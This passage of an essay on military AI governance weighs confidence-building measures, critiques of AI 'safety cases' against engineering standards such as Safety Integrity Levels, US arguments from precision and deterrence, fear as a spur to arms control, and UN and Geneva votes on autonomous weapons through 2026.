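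Founders Pledge says these dangers are neglected because the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian issues, the few researchers who study strategic risks receive little money, and the most popular remedy, a treaty banning "killer robots", is not the most achievable one. It recommends that donors fund both research on strategic risks and work on confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

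During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, without either navy giving up any weapons. For military AI, rivals could agree to identify uncrewed vessels clearly or announce certain tests in advance. Founders Pledge would start with the states most likely to build and use autonomous systems, possibly in bilateral talks, instead of trying to include every state.

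Confidence-building measures have an obvious advantage when one unwilling state can block a worldwide agreement. But naval officers could see whether the other side's ships were keeping their distance, while nobody can tell by looking at a drone how much its software decides. The measures also do nothing for a person whom a machine selects and kills in a war that never escalates, so someone who objects to such killing on grounds of dignity would still want the weapons banned.

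Diplomats have given strategic risks some attention. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes a warning in a 2025 UN text about an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. But a sentence in a resolution does not replace a research programme, so Founders Pledge may still be right about where the money goes.

### Existential risk and safety standards

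In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have invoked existential risk and a supposed arms race with China to replace established safety standards with weaker ones, and that this has made military adoption easier. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

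The argument starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished individual risk, now defined as one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. He thought democratic governments weigh both, while autocratic governments and military organisations give too much weight to societal risk. He also thought engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested capping each person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 10,000 and having designers aim for a far lower figure.

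Khlaaf and Myers West think the process has gone wrong for AI in four steps:

1. No democratic body has decided how much risk from AI the public should accept.
2. AI companies and safety organisations make that decision themselves, and justify it by citing existential risk and competition with China.
3. They borrow terms from safety engineering but change what the terms mean.
4. Defence officials see familiar words, assume that a system meets familiar standards, and approve it.

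Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the "safety case". In traditional engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Somebody must first decide what "acceptably safe" means. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to decide this as well. They also criticise other AI researchers for building safety cases around claims such as "the model will not cause a 'large-scale catastrophe'" without defining or quantifying such a catastrophe.

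Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use for critical equipment, are much more exact. Each level limits how often a system may fail when someone needs it. The last column shows roughly how many tests in a row a system must pass to give 95 per cent confidence that it meets the level's upper limit. If that limit is *p*, the number is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

| Level | Permitted chance of failure | Tests without a failure |
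|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 per cent | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 per cent | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 per cent | 30,000 |

The calculation assumes independent tests in realistic conditions, which are hard to arrange for a weapon or a targeting system. A major software update could mean restarting the tests. But a general benchmark, such as a set of puzzles, gives no comparable evidence about any particular military use. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no single test for all vehicles.

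Khlaaf and Myers West offer some evidence that defence officials have accepted weaker tests. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to develop a way to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. They say the task force tested broad capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and that its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

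This is reasonable evidence of poor testing, but it doesn't show that talk of existential risk caused the poor testing. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and armed forces have other reasons to want AI quickly. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote US Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future will not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". They think vague, speculative uses of "safety" made the word easier to dismiss. But Vance may have opposed regulation whatever anyone meant by safety.

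Defenders of AI safety work can ask for evidence of each causal step, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* does for the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harm. They can also reply that capability tests serve a different purpose from traditional safety cases, which require a specific use. Before anyone has chosen a use for a general-purpose model, its developer needs to know whether it could help someone build a weapon.

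Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful when developers combine them with systematic safety methods, which narrows the disagreement. Such tests may be a sensible way to look for unknown dangers, but they are poor evidence that a model is safe enough to recommend targets, and the critics have the better case here.

Anthropic's record partly supports both sides. The company warns about extreme risks from AI, yet its model became part of Maven, which supports the charge that safety-minded developers have helped military adoption. But it also openly clashed with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons, which is hard to explain if its concern about safety only served to speed adoption.

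### Precision, deterrence and one-sided restraint

The United States made the fullest opposing case in a working paper of 4 November 2026 for the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. Its central claim, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), is that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". For instance, a missile that can recognise a tank might avoid a bus nearby. On this view, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States also denies that anyone has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate.

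Edwards quotes no casualty figures in support of the claim about civilians. Even if it is true of a single strike, it may not be true of a whole war. Suppose that better software halves the average number of civilians killed in each strike, but lets an army strike three times as many targets:

- Without the software: 100 strikes × 2 deaths = 200 deaths
- With the software: 300 strikes × 1 death = 300 deaths

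Each strike has become safer, but the total harm to civilians has risen by half. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives later, so this calculation doesn't settle the matter either. Still, a government that claims to protect civilians should report both the harm per strike and the total.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably than humans do. Soldiers make different mistakes at different times, whereas a flaw in shared software could affect every weapon that uses it on the same day.

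Deterrence is another argument for military AI. A state that can respond quickly and accurately may discourage an attack, and giving up this ability while a rival keeps it may invite one. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing each worry that holding back would help the other.

This is a good argument against restraint by one side, but not against a treaty that both sides keep. Opponents of a treaty also need to show that rivals would cheat or refuse to join. They have some grounds for expecting cheating, because an army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with a software update, which inspectors would find harder to check than the number of missile silos. The American paper adds that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it, and that governments could update non-binding rules more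 quickly as technology changes.

The United States voted for a UN resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 but against one in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US objection that the 2025 text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path".

The argument that AI makes weapons more precise doesn't address the main catastrophic concern. An AI system could guide missiles more accurately than any person and still make nuclear war more likely, for example if it guided one into an early-warning satellite.

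### Fear as a reason to regulate

Pedro Kritski, a philosophy researcher at the University of São Paulo, and Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, want people to take such worst cases seriously. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology threatened the continuation of human life, and that people can agree more easily on evils to avoid than on goods to pursue. On this view, fear is useful because imagining the worst consequences of a choice helps people see what they need to protect.

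Kritski and Almeida worry about extreme harm from the way people use AI, including wars that become faster, more automated and harder to oversee, rather than about machines that decide to exterminate humanity. They argue that fear of such harm could create political support for regulation, and cite nuclear arms control and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as precedents.

The nuclear precedent partly supports them, because fear helped produce rules that made the competition less dangerous long before it helped reduce the number of weapons. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened leaders in Washington and Moscow, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

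Fear also drove the competition. The United States began its atomic bomb programme partly because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, though Germany never came close. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead. Belief in this "missile gap" encouraged a larger American build-up.

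The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits a whole class of weapons, but it is a weaker precedent for military AI than it first appears. Fear of disease only partly explains the ban. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them given the country's large nuclear arsenal, whereas armed forces find AI useful every day. The convention also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

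The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons may be a closer, if less dramatic, precedent for the autonomous weapons talks, which fall under the same convention. States agreed to the ban without anyone having to claim that the lasers could destroy civilisation. It was easier to accept because armies had not come to depend on the weapons.

Whether fear leads to regulation or an arms race depends a good deal on what people fear. Fear of an accidental war gives both sides a reason to cooperate, since it would be a disaster for both, but fear of a rival's superior AI gives each side a reason to build more. Calling military AI catastrophic can encourage either reaction. Jonas's advice to imagine the worst doesn't settle which fear should guide policy, because a defence minister may consider defeat the worst outcome.

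Kritski and Almeida recognise part of this problem. They warn that describing AI as a race may increase the risks both sides want to avoid, and point out that rivalry did not prevent cooperation during the Cold War. Their case would be stronger if they explained how leaders could raise alarm about an accident without raising alarm about the rival. Shared crisis procedures are one possible answer, because each government can benefit from them even if it distrusts the other.

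### What states agreed in New York and Geneva

UN votes show broad support for rules, but that support depends heavily on the subject. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on resolutions before they go to the full Assembly. The resolutions do not bind states.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 |
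| General Assembly, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 |
| First Committee, autumn 2025 | AI in the military domain | 163 | 5 |
| First Committee, autumn 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 |

UN records show that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, with 15 abstentions. Seven states abstained in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The October 2026 figures come from press reports. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine states abstained, including China. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that China says it would support a binding agreement once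 conditions are ripe.

The resolution on nuclear command dealt with the most plausible route from military AI to a global catastrophe, yet it received the least support. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to the UN record and Reaching Critical Will's list: North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that a state wants machines to launch missiles. But the result shows that a catastrophic risk can be hard to address by vote when the states responsible for it don't want outside rules.

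On 4 September 2026, the expert group at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus, according to a UN transcript. The report included elements of a possible agreement, but the group did not decide whether that agreement would be binding. By then, 130 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups.

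The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what to do next. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on new rules, the ICRC and campaigners wanted to finish within a year, and the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. Any of the 128 parties could in effect veto the result. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia used that power on the first day, blocking the agenda over a demand that observers speak only at the end of the session.

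Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The group can recommend that the instrument be binding, but states have not committed to making it so.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The outcome partly supports Founders Pledge's view that a ban is hard to achieve, at least in a forum where the main military powers can block it.

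Campaigners could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did in the 1990s and 2000s. Those treaties influenced some countries that never joined, but they did not bind the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect civilians in many wars, but it would do less to limit an arms race among countries that did not join.

The Geneva mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. AI that recommends targets to a commander or sorts nuclear warnings would need other agreements. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, and Kritski and Almeida see the two rivals' discussion of crisis procedures as a sign that both take the danger seriously. Such talks are closer to what Founders Pledge recommends, but they exclude most governments.
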